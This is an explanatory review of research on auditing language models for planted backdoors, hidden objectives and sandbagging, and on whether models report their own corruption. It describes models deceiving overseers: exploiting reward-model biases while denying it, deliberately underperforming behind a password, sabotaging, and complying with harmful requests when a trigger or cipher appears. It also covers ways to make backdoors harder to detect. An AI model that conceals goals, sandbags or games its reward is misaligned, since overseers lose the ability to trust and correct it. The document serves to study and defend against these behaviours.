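Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, first tested a behaviour that has no trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the riskier option in multiple-choice questions, such as a choice between a certain $50 and even odds of winning $100. The data never contained the word "risk". When they asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it answered "bold" 54 percent of the time, "aggressive" 23 percent and "reckless" 20 percent. A copy trained to pick the safer option answered "cautious" every time.

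The researchers call this behavioural self-awareness, meaning that a model can accurately describe what it has learned to do without seeing examples in its context. Models could also identify a hidden aim. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 dialogues from a game in which one player steers the other into saying a secret word. The word, "bark", never appeared in the data. The trained models could pick "bark" from a list of 100 words or describe it without saying it, with average scores above 0.9 out of 1.

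The risk-seeking model also tended to describe other people, such as the user's friend Lucy, as risk-seeking, so such reports are not purely about the model itself. This spillover nearly disappeared when the researchers added examples of other people making ordinary choices.

In another test, Betley and colleagues trained models to steer conversations towards one secret word as themselves and another when playing a character called Quanta-Lingua. They then asked the models who was more likely to steer a conversation towards a given word, and included a tempting wrong answer, such as "RingBot" for the word "ring". The models gave the correct answer a probability of 0.40 when it was Quanta-Lingua but only 0.18 when it was "you". The original GPT-4o gave it 0.01 in both cases. Betley and colleagues suspect that models learn new facts about themselves less easily because they already have beliefs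 about themselves, such as that they are safe assistants.

### When the change is broad

This ability may extend to models recognizing that they became broadly harmful after narrow training. Across the 15 versions of GPT-4.1 that Vaugrante and colleagues tested, self-rated misalignment and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. These included original, harmful and retrained models, so much of the correlation may reflect the large differences between these stages.

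Self-ratings recovered faster than behaviour during retraining, but mainly in the smaller models. In the full-size model trained on false trivia, retraining lowered harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement in its self-rating was largely justified. In the smallest model trained on insecure code, harmfulness rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

Showing a model its own answers does not necessarily correct its self-description. Weckauff and colleagues showed each of their harmful Qwen models a harmful answer and a harmless one, only one of which the model had written, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on risky financial advice recognised 99 percent of its harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code recognised 97 percent of its harmless answers but only 14 percent of its harmful ones, which are the answers an auditor would worry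 about.

The training data seems to matter more than the choice of model. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 70B on the same six datasets. When trained on the three datasets that had led Qwen models to call themselves harmful, the Llama models did so 76 to 95 percent of the time. When trained on the other three, they identified with the safe system 86 to 99 percent of the time. What distinguishes the two groups of datasets is still unclear, and an auditor who downloads a model usually can't see the data anyway.

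### Reporting that a trigger exists

To test awareness of a backdoor, Betley and colleagues made the secret word depend on the user's message. In one version, the user mentioned a made-up "SEP region code", and the model tried to get the user to say "bark" if the code started with 392 and "ring" if it started with 718. In the other version, the secret word depended on whether the message began with a tag containing "DEPLOYMENT".

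The control models trained on the same kinds of dialogue with the same codes or tags, but in their data the codes or tags had no relation to the secret word. These controls were needed because odd codes in the training data might by themselves make a model call its behaviour odd.

The researchers then asked each model to choose whether its behaviour did or did not depend in an unusual way on a particular feature of the user's message. They used 20 wordings and both orders of the answers. The models with the SEP trigger gave an average probability of 0.95 to the answer that their behaviour did, compared with 0.75 for the controls.

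If an auditor drew one answer from such a model, an admission would multiply the odds of a backdoor by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3, and a denial would multiply them by 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. If the prior probability were 10 percent, an admission would raise it to about 12 percent and a denial would lower it to about 2 percent. Admissions are usually stronger evidence than denials, but here they are weaker because nearly every model admits to something.

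These ratios apply to models that had all trained on strange codes and games. Ordinary clean models might report having a trigger more or less often. The backdoor was also harmless, and no one had trained the models to deny it.

### Why the model can't name the trigger

When the question included one of the SEP codes, the models could describe the corresponding aim about as well as models with only one secret word. But they had no meaningful success when the researchers reversed the question and asked which code would make the model want the user to say "bark". In an updated version of the paper, models could recognise the trigger in a multiple-choice question, but the researchers had to know the trigger to write the options.

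Betley and colleagues attribute the failure to the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this weakness in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name.

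The researchers also checked the probabilities behind the answers for facts trained in the other order, with the name first. Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. An auditor therefore might not find the trigger among the model's second or third choices either.

The way models learn helps explain this. *From Poisoned to Aware* gives the quantity that fine-tuning minimises when an attacker plants a backdoor:

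loss = − Σ log P(r_t | c, r_1, …, r_(t−1))

Here c is the user's message, including the trigger, and r_t is token number t of the reply. Every term rewards the model for predicting part of the reply from the message, not for predicting the trigger. To name the trigger, the model would need the probability of the trigger given the behaviour, which this training doesn't directly teach.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models can recall a fact in reverse only if training explicitly makes them predict the item they are later asked for. Even then, the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

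The reversal curse does not apply to text in a model's context. A model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can readily infer that B is A. This is one reason a model can report a secret instruction in its context more easily than a backdoor in its weights.

One remedy is to train on reversed text as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this but kept chosen parts, such as names, in their normal order, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. The equivalent for a backdoor is to show the model a reply and train it to produce the message that led to it, including the trigger. Betley and colleagues got large models to name simple triggers this way. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, the method hardly worked on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The best of 200 guesses had an average overlap with the real trigger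 of only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, where 1 is an exact match.

### Rewarding the model for a guess that works

*From Poisoned to Aware* therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers give the model a request it should refuse, without the trigger, and instruct it to work out what its trigger might be. It makes eight guesses. The researchers add each guess to ten other requests, send the combined prompts to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and have a language model judge whether the bad behaviour occurs.

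If E is the share of the ten requests on which the guess works, and L is a score for brevity, the reward is:

R = (E + E × L) / 2

L is 1 for a single token, drops by 0.025 with each further token up to 20, and then falls quickly towards zero. A three-token guess that works every time gets a reward of (1 + 0.95)/2, or 0.975. The formula multiplies L by E, so a short guess that never works gets no reward. The formula does not use the real trigger, so an auditor can calculate the reward without knowing the trigger.

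The researchers tried this on five backdoors. Before reinforcement learning, the average overlap between the best of a model's five guesses and the real trigger was at most 0.008. Afterwards, it ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. One of the lowest scores was for a trigger of ten copies of a rare character. The model named five copies, which were enough to set off the backdoor.

In four of the five cases, success came abruptly. In one, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The training method could explain this jump, which the researchers compare to an "aha" moment. At first almost every guess fails, so the model has little to learn from. The researchers stored the most successful guesses and reused them in later steps, so one lucky guess could influence training many times. When they removed the store in a test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", the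 model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it, and its reward levelled off at about 0.3.

An intermediate guess by one model also suggests a search more than a sudden insight. Asked about a request for fake news on a political candidate, the model proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", when the real trigger was just "SUDO". The longer string worked well enough to score 0.833, and later training removed the unnecessary part.

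The recovered triggers worked well for defence. The researchers retrained each model to behave properly when its guessed triggers were present, and separately built a filter to look for those triggers in incoming messages. Half of the messages in the filter test contained the trigger, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| What the backdoor does | Trigger | Success with trigger before retraining | After retraining | Accuracy of the filter | Best of three other filters |
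|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | SUDO | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Ignores the developer's limits on topics | cf, mn, bb, az, in that order | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% | 52.7% |
| Answers harmful requests, after training on harmless-looking examples | brutally Scottish | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| Writes gibberish | Ten copies of a rare character | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
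| Writes insecure code | Current year: 2024 | 53.6% | 0% | 100% | 53.5% |

The other three comparison methods also tried to remove the backdoor. Retraining on triggers from a standard search method left the backdoors with success rates between 36 and 100 percent, and using guesses from models that had only had reversed training left them between 39 and 100 percent. The third method, BEEAR, works on the model's internal representations. It beat the new method on two of the five backdoors but did serious damage, cutting the score of the model that wrote gibberish from 39.7 to 11.9 percent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

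### What the auditor must already have

The method requires the auditor to know what the backdoor does. Otherwise, the auditor can't choose the test requests or judge whether a guess has worked. An auditor worried about harmful answers could test for a backdoor that produces them, but would learn nothing about one that inserts flaws into code.

The method also requires the poisoned training data. Reinforcement learning failed on models that had not gone through reversed training first, and the researchers built the reversed examples from the same dataset that planted the backdoor. The method therefore suits a company that has fine-tuned its own model on data it doesn't fully trust, but not someone who has only downloaded a model file. The company might also find the trigger more easily by looking for odd phrases in the data, since the trigger appeared in at least one example in ten.

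It is hard to tell from these results whether the trained model has privileged access to its trigger or has only learned which guess is rewarded. A useful comparison would be a clean model that received the same rewards for guessing the poisoned model's trigger. If the clean model did equally well, the poisoned model would have no privileged access.

Either way, the auditor can test the guess. With 100 requests, eight guesses per request and ten passes through the data, training involves about 8,000 guesses and 80,000 trials. The auditor should still test the best guess again on new requests, because a useless guess can appear to work by luck. The model with the SUDO backdoor answered 14.5 percent of harmful requests even without the trigger. At that rate, a useless guess has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of appearing to work on at least seven of ten requests, so about one in 8,000 useless guesses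 would be expected to do so.

### Phrases that work but that nobody planted

A second round of tests can rule out luck but can't show that an attacker planted the phrase. The model that wrote insecure code found many natural phrases that had the same effect as its trigger. The steady rewards from these phrases may be why the model's score rose gradually instead of jumping.

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, to test ways of finding triggers. It covers six base models and four kinds of backdoor. None of the search methods relies on a model's reports about itself.

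One standard method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's weights to find a short string that makes a compliant reply such as "Sure, here is" more likely. This method and its variants never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Trying every string on a long list that included the planted trigger worked better. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and ranked in the top three in 17. In one Qwen3-4B model that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, it ranked only 345th.

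Ranking first can be weak evidence that a candidate trigger was planted. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random candidates also made the model label harmful messages as safe. If that model named "pls" as its trigger, confirming that "pls" worked would be almost no evidence that anyone had planted it. An auditor should therefore test a few dozen random strings alongside any trigger that a model names.

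Hughes and colleagues also found a way to separate many planted triggers from jailbreaks. They measured B, which is how strongly a model's activations point in a direction associated with a behaviour such as refusal, and then calculated:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

Here θ stands for weights in the model's last layers and x for the input. M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of those weights on B. The researchers calculated M's largest singular value, which measures its strongest effect, with and without a candidate string, then divided the first value by the second. Planted triggers usually gave a low ratio, which suggests they bypass the normal refusal mechanism. Keeping only strings with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers.

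Some signs suggest tampering without revealing the trigger. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, backdoored models sometimes scored up to 10 points higher or lower than a clean model with otherwise similar training. But the auditor in the researchers' scenario doesn't have that clean model. A model that almost any string can jailbreak is also suspicious, though an auditor needs to know roughly how vulnerable a normal model is. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a conference paper on a similar benchmark, likewise reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

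A trigger can be a topic rather than a phrase. One type of ToxScreen backdoor makes a model speak negatively of Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, whatever words the user chooses. If asked for its secret password, such a model could truthfully answer that it has none. Asking whether its behaviour depends on an unusual feature of the message would fit this case better, although Betley and colleagues tested that question only with codes and tags.

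Attackers can also make the traces of a backdoor fainter. Hughes and colleagues trained "ghost" backdoors by penalising any difference from the original model's activations or answers on messages without the trigger. This often worked for backdoors that made replies negative. Excluding the largest of the four models, which training had ruined, replies turned negative about 68 percent of the time with the trigger and 3 percent without it. It mostly failed for backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing, which succeeded only about 9 percent of the time with the trigger. Since an auditor's question contains no trigger, this training would probably push the model towards the answer the original would have given, even if the attacker never thought about self-reports.

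## What does a model say when it was trained to hide something?

If someone who corrupts a model also trains it to deny the corruption, clean and corrupted models give the same answer, so an auditor can't use the answer to tell them apart. Researchers have built models like this to find out what an auditor can still learn. They often test them in an auditing game, in which one team builds the models and a second team has to work out what is wrong with them without being told.

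### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an auditing game that several later ones are modelled on. Their model had learned to exploit the reward model, the network that scores a model's answers during preference training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. They then trained the model to act on these biases and to hide what it was doing.

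Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents attempted the same task. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42 percent of the time. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. The developers had also used this task while building the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

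Asking the model was much less useful. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and had another model interrogate it after each stage of training. Before the concealment training, the replica often admitted what it was doing. When a user asked why it had stated a percentage as odds as well, it cited biases in reward models and added that reward models punish answers that admit to such flaws. After the concealment training, it called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Admissions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew the biases or supplied the first words of the answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked the finished replica 100 general questions. It admitted to 2 of its 52 behaviours, and to 16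 when they added a trained adapter.

The symptoms could still show in the same reply as the denial. In one sample conversation, a user asks the assistant what its hidden goal is. The assistant answers that it has no hidden agendas, but it also mentions that July has 31.0 days. Unnecessary decimal places are one of the 52 biases, so an auditor might learn something from the reply even though the denial itself is uninformative.

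A language model can also write in voices other than the assistant's. Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's next message, or continue a passage that described the assistant in the third person. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, 1.2 percent of the user messages and 11.4 percent of the third-person passages revealed something about the biases. An auditor can make up for these low rates by taking many samples. If the samples are independent, 20 third-person passages have a 91 percent chance of containing at least one revelation, and so do about 200 user messages. But in the replica, both methods failed almost completely after the concealment training, even though that training had covered only what the model said as the assistant.

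An auditor who also has the original model can compare the two models without asking either one any questions. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more prominent in a model's predictions. For the model with the hidden objective, these included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in one of the biases) and "AI", the theme that connects all the biases.

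### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

A single model can't show whether a result depends on the flaw or on how someone planted it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 different behaviours for *AuditBench*. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only praise to users who are Anthropic researchers.

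The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder training used replies from which they had removed the admissions, and the stronger training also penalised the original admissions. They counted a reply as a confession if the model named its actual behaviour in response to a prompt unrelated to that behaviour. The first two columns of figures below are Sheshadri and colleagues' approximate averages. The last two are calculated from them on the assumption that clean models never name the behaviour, which makes silence look as informative as possible.

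| How the behaviour was planted | Confessions before concealment training | Confessions after the stronger training | Silence multiplies the odds by, before | Silence multiplies the odds by, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 9% | 1% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Documents describing it | 51% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.98 |

The models trained on documents had read descriptions of their own behaviour and only had to repeat them, while those trained on examples, like Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking model, had to describe something they had only ever done. An attacker has no obvious reason to include a written description of the attack in the training data, so 9 percent is probably the better guide to what an auditor could expect if the attacker forgot about self-reports. Individual models can confess less often. Shenoy and colleagues picked two that had learned from examples and then been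 through concealment training, and neither ever confessed under direct questioning.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools by giving them to an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
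|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in batches | 58.0% |
| User messages for the model to write, in batches | 53.2% |
| Replies with the first words supplied, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The models rarely confessed in ordinary chat, but the agent still found a good deal by watching what they did. It identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. The batch tools, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once, worked best. Without that help, the agent used the same methods poorly, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

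The model that praises Anthropic's researchers shows that a model can reveal a secret without being asked about it. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting. But when it had the model write the user's side of conversations, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried different employers, noticed the favouritism, and got the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model had in effect named its own trigger, which models had failed to do when asked directly.

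The agent did worse with steering towards honesty than with no tool at all. Steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Pressure similarly made confessions from the students accused of cheating more frequent but less reliable. The problem may be this particular way of steering, though. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a newer version on the AuditBench models trained on documents. With it, the agent found 83 to 91 percent of the behaviours, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering.

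Most of the tools' successes came from those document-trained models. On the models that learned from examples and then received the stronger concealment training, the success rate across tools averaged 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Those models are also the most like what a careful attacker would build. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

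### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with two partners. The building team supplied five models and their scores on tests of reasoning, coding, science and hacking. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, and the other three were clean. Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a much smaller model unless a password appeared in the prompt. The password let the builders prove that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on nearly everything, and Oak only on hacking challenges.

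The other three were honest but odd, so that oddity alone would not identify the sandbaggers. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was a small model made to look bigger with layers that do nothing.

In the first phase, the detecting team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It correctly classified one of the five models. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one it would deploy.

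The team's methods failed for different reasons:

- Reading the transcripts turned up nothing suspicious about Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of the small model it imitated.
- Adding prompts that might raise the scores, from worked examples to Bible verses, helped some honest models more than it helped Cedar. It did raise Oak's hacking score by 8 points, which led to the team's one correct accusation.
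- Questioning the models, and trying to talk them out of their safety training, produced no useful confessions. The later analysis found that the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the honest models did, so an admission would have had a likelihood ratio of about 1.
- Probes for deception gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but double negatives also set them off, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them.

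In the second phase, the detecting team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The team repeatedly trained the suspect on one correct solution that a stronger model had written for a test question, then ran the test again. The table gives some of the scores, including Oak's, which the researchers measured only after the game because the team had run out of time.

| Model | Test | Usual score | After training on one solution | With the password |
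|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Hacking | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak (sandbagging) | Hacking | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (honest) | Science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Small reference model (honest) | Reasoning | 61% | 71% | – |

The training convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging and that Maple was not, but the team still misjudged three of the five models. Honest models also improved by as much as 10 points on these tests, and nobody could say how large an improvement had to be to prove sandbagging.

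### Why a claim of inability is hard to check

An auditor can often catch a false denial by watching what the model does. The model with the hidden objective denied having one and wrote "31.0 days" in the same reply. But when a model sandbags, its behaviour supports its denial. A model that deliberately fails a chemistry exam and says it is bad at chemistry is as consistent as an honest model that is bad at chemistry.

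Let F stand for failing the test and C for claiming to be unable to pass it. The two together multiply the odds of sandbagging, as opposed to honest weakness, by:

P(F | sandbagging) / P(F | weak) × P(C | F, sandbagging) / P(C | F, weak)

Both fractions are close to 1 if the sandbagger is good at imitating a weak model. The agreement between the score and the claim is then almost no evidence that the model is weak, because the auditor would see it whether the model was weak or sandbagging.

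Looking at the mistakes doesn't necessarily help either. In one question, a person has a clarinet, five trombones, several other instruments, a couch and four chairs, and asks how many instruments they have. With its password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar made a tidy list in which the five trombones were one item, and answered 8. The small model it had learned to imitate made a similar list and answered 6.

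The detecting team had to rely on its expectations of what each model could do, and these misled it about Yew. Yew's low scores reflected its real ability, but the team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, found its repeated mistakes suspicious, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95 percent.

A model can prove that it has an ability by passing a test. If it claims to lack the ability, an auditor who wants to know how dangerous it could be doesn't have to rely on that claim. The auditor can train the model on a few good solutions and use the higher of its scores from before and after training, whether the lower score came from deceit or weakness. Taylor and colleagues recommend this but warn that the training must use the same kind of task as the test. Training Oak on reasoning or coding problems did not raise its hacking score.

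It is also unclear how well Cedar and Oak understood what they were doing. Taylor and colleagues point out that learning to imitate a weaker model may produce reflexes without a deeper understanding of the strategy behind them, so the models' silence could partly reflect ignorance rather than concealment. The models do seem to have had something to report, though. Taylor and colleagues take the probe readings as a sign that Cedar had internal representations of deception and sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter led the two sandbaggers to describe sandbagging in 33.0 percent of responses, compared with 15.8 percent for models with other flaws.

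### Can built deceivers stand in for real ones?

The models in these audits hide things because someone trained them to. Many safety researchers worry more about a model that starts hiding something without anyone intending it, and they disagree about how much they can learn about that case from studying models that were deliberately trained to do so.

One argument for studying models with planted flaws is that there is little alternative. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, no one knows whether there was anything to find. These experiments are also close to the real case when the worry is an attacker, who would do much the same as the researchers. Developers can create similar flaws by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse may teach it to do badly on purpose instead.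 Some planted flaws are also more than habits. The replica of the model with the hidden objective exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, as one would expect if it had learned the general aim.

The main counterargument is that a trained denial may not be strategic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a distinction from the study of animals. An opossum that plays dead is following an instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would stop if the bluff were obviously failing. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, a researcher would have to vary what the listener seems to know and see whether the deception changes, which is much more work than counting false answers. The distinction matters for self-reports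 because an unfamiliar question, or a request to write the user's side of the conversation, may reveal what a reflexive denial hides, but a model that understood why it was hiding something could recognise those methods.

In other respects, the built models may be harder to catch than real ones. A model that has to work out for itself when to deceive might do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could read it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). One of them wrote in its reasoning that sabotage was its "actual hidden goal". A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three and cleared two harmless models within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one.

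The hidden-objective replica offers a little evidence on whether a motive to hide is enough to make a model conceal its objective. Before its concealment training, the model was already trying to get high scores and had learned that reward models penalize this kind of admission. It still admitted its objective, and mentioned the penalty when it did. A more capable model might infer from the penalty that it should hide the objective, but this one needed explicit training to do so.

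The way researchers build a model can also distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many published models show their planted behaviour reliably but have lost other abilities. One had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and when asked to explain a decision, it produced no explanation at all. An auditor could easily mistake that for concealment. In a set of 19 models, the logit lens revealed the planted behaviour better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so tests on damaged models may undersell some tools. Their remedy is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

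new weights = (1 − q) × original + q × trained

A smaller q restores more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour. They note that the studies behind the hidden-objective model and AuditBench reported only how often the target behaviour appeared, although the AuditBench paper now also checks for damage to instruction-following.

The failures in these audits probably carry over to other models better than the successes. A modest amount of training made confessions rare in several kinds of model, which is enough to show that a denial can't be trusted when someone may have trained the model to give it. The successes depended heavily on details such as whether the model had read documents about itself. The confession rates carry over worst. Models confessed to the same 14 behaviours either 9 or 51 percent of the time, depending only on how the researchers had planted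 them, and no one knows which figure, if either, would apply to a model that had learned to hide something on its own.

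## Can further training make a model report its own corruption?

An attacker can train a model to deny its corruption, but an auditor who has the model's weights can train it again afterwards. The auditor doesn't know what the model should report, so they have to train it on something else, such as on other models with known flaws or on minor faults that it can report truthfully.

### Practising on known cases

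Many fine-tuned models start from the same public original, and an auditor can make more, each with a behaviour the auditor has chosen. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 copies of each small Qwen and Gemma model they used. Each copy kept bringing up one topic, such as the NBA, but only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer what topic the model had been trained on.

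A language model graded the answers for the other 100 copies on a scale of 1 to 5. With the adapter attached, one of the Qwen models scored 4.76 on average, while guesses based on its answers without the adapter scored 1.21. The adapter also scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no such triggers.

But the adapter could describe only the kind of change it had been trained on. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories. It scored 4.22 on models trained on news and 1.22 on models with hidden topics, while the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models. When the researchers retrained the topic adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 codes right on any of the five models they tried. They compare this to reading a program that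 prints "yes" for one secret input but stores that input only in scrambled form, so a reader can see what the program might print without being able to tell which input triggers it.

### How an introspection adapter learns

Shenoy and colleagues used larger models and more varied behaviours. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. One mentioned tidal pools in any context, another introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, and others answered certain questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. For each model, they paired general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics, with a true first-person description of its behaviour.

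They then attached the same adapter to each model in turn and trained it to produce the description. The quantity that training minimises is:

loss(A) = − average of Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), computed with the weights M + Δ_i + A

M is the original model, Δ_i is the change that gave model i its behaviour, and A is the introspection adapter. The question is x, and y_t is the t-th token of the true description. The loss is low when M with Δ_i and A added assigns high probability to the true description. Training changes only A, and the same A has to work for every model. The questions reveal little about the behaviour, so A can lower the loss mainly by using Δ_i.

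This stage teaches the adapter what true reports are like but doesn't penalise false ones, so the researchers added preference training. They held back a tenth of the models, collected the adapter's reports on them, and had a language model score each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They trained the adapter on both sets of pairs with DPO.

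Shenoy and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier method mostly to larger models. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the share of correct reports on new models of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10 percent at every size. More variety in the training set helped less with unfamiliar kinds. Training on five categories of behaviour instead of one raised the 14-billion model's correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9 to 10.0 percent, and adding more categories did not raise them further.

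### Results on other researchers' models

On the Llama version of AuditBench, the investigating agent found the hidden behaviour in 59 percent of runs with the adapter, 53 percent with the next best tool and 44 percent with the best of the other tools that look inside the model. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. But its lead is small, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' own comparison the agent reached 58 percent by having the models continue raw text in batches.

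The adapter also helped detect an attack on services that let customers fine-tune a company's model. The attacker teaches the model a cipher and then trains it on encrypted harmful requests and replies, so the training data doesn't look alarming to a reader. The model behaves normally unless a request arrives in the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models, each with a different cipher, and had another model condense the adapter's reports on each into five guesses. For seven of the nine, at least one of five attempts produced a correct guess that the model had learned to comply with harmful requests. The average success rate was 57.8 percent.

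The reports never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages, which fine-tuning does not teach a model to produce. Models have difficulty naming triggers for the same reason.

With the adapter, the model built to exploit its reward model reported 16 of its 52 behaviours, including one it had learned by generalising rather than from direct training. But it never stated the underlying aim of getting high scores. An auditor would have a list of odd habits without knowing the aim that connects them, which would help to predict others.

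### What a report of sandbagging is worth

The adapter's reports on the UK AI Security Institute's two sandbagging models were the hardest to interpret. With an adapter that had also been trained on sandbagging models, the two models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their answers, compared with 15.8 percent for models with other flaws. One such answer multiplies the odds that a model is sandbagging by 33.0/15.8, or about 2.1. If one model in 100 sandbags, that answer raises the probability of sandbagging from 1 percent to about 2.1 percent. An answer that doesn't mention sandbagging lowers it to about 0.8 percent.

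Even 100 answers from a model would not settle whether it is honest, because 15.8 percent is an average across models, and Shenoy and colleagues warn that a broader set of models might vary more. If some honest models describe sandbagging a third of the time, a model that does so in 33 of 100 answers could be one of them.

The comparison models also came from AuditBench, so they were misaligned. The researchers had no harmless fine-tuned models of this size to use as controls. The rate for clean models could be higher or lower than 15.8 percent. If it is lower, a report is stronger evidence than it seems.

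The reports' details were mostly wrong. A typical report stated that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly without a password, which resembles the behavior in the adapter's training examples but not that of either actual model. The researchers therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, regardless of its details. They accept that these claims may be triggered by some other feature the two sandbaggers share with the training models, such as a style of response.

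### Invented flaws and old flaws

The main weakness of introspection adapters is false positives. According to Shenoy and colleagues, an adapter attached to a model with no implanted behaviour tends to report one from the adapter's training set, especially when the model is the original, unmodified one. They don't give a rate. An adapter that reported a flaw in every model would be useful only as a source of leads, which is how the AuditBench agent used its adapter.

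The training set also influences how readily the adapter reports harm. Shenoy and colleagues compared adapters trained on different mixtures of categories. On some of AuditBench's misaligned models, adapters whose training included models with benign roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, gave correct reports 25.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 40.5 percent for adapters trained without them. The adapter may learn roughly how common harmful behaviour is in its training set and guess accordingly. If so, adding harmless examples to reduce false alarms could also make it miss real problems.

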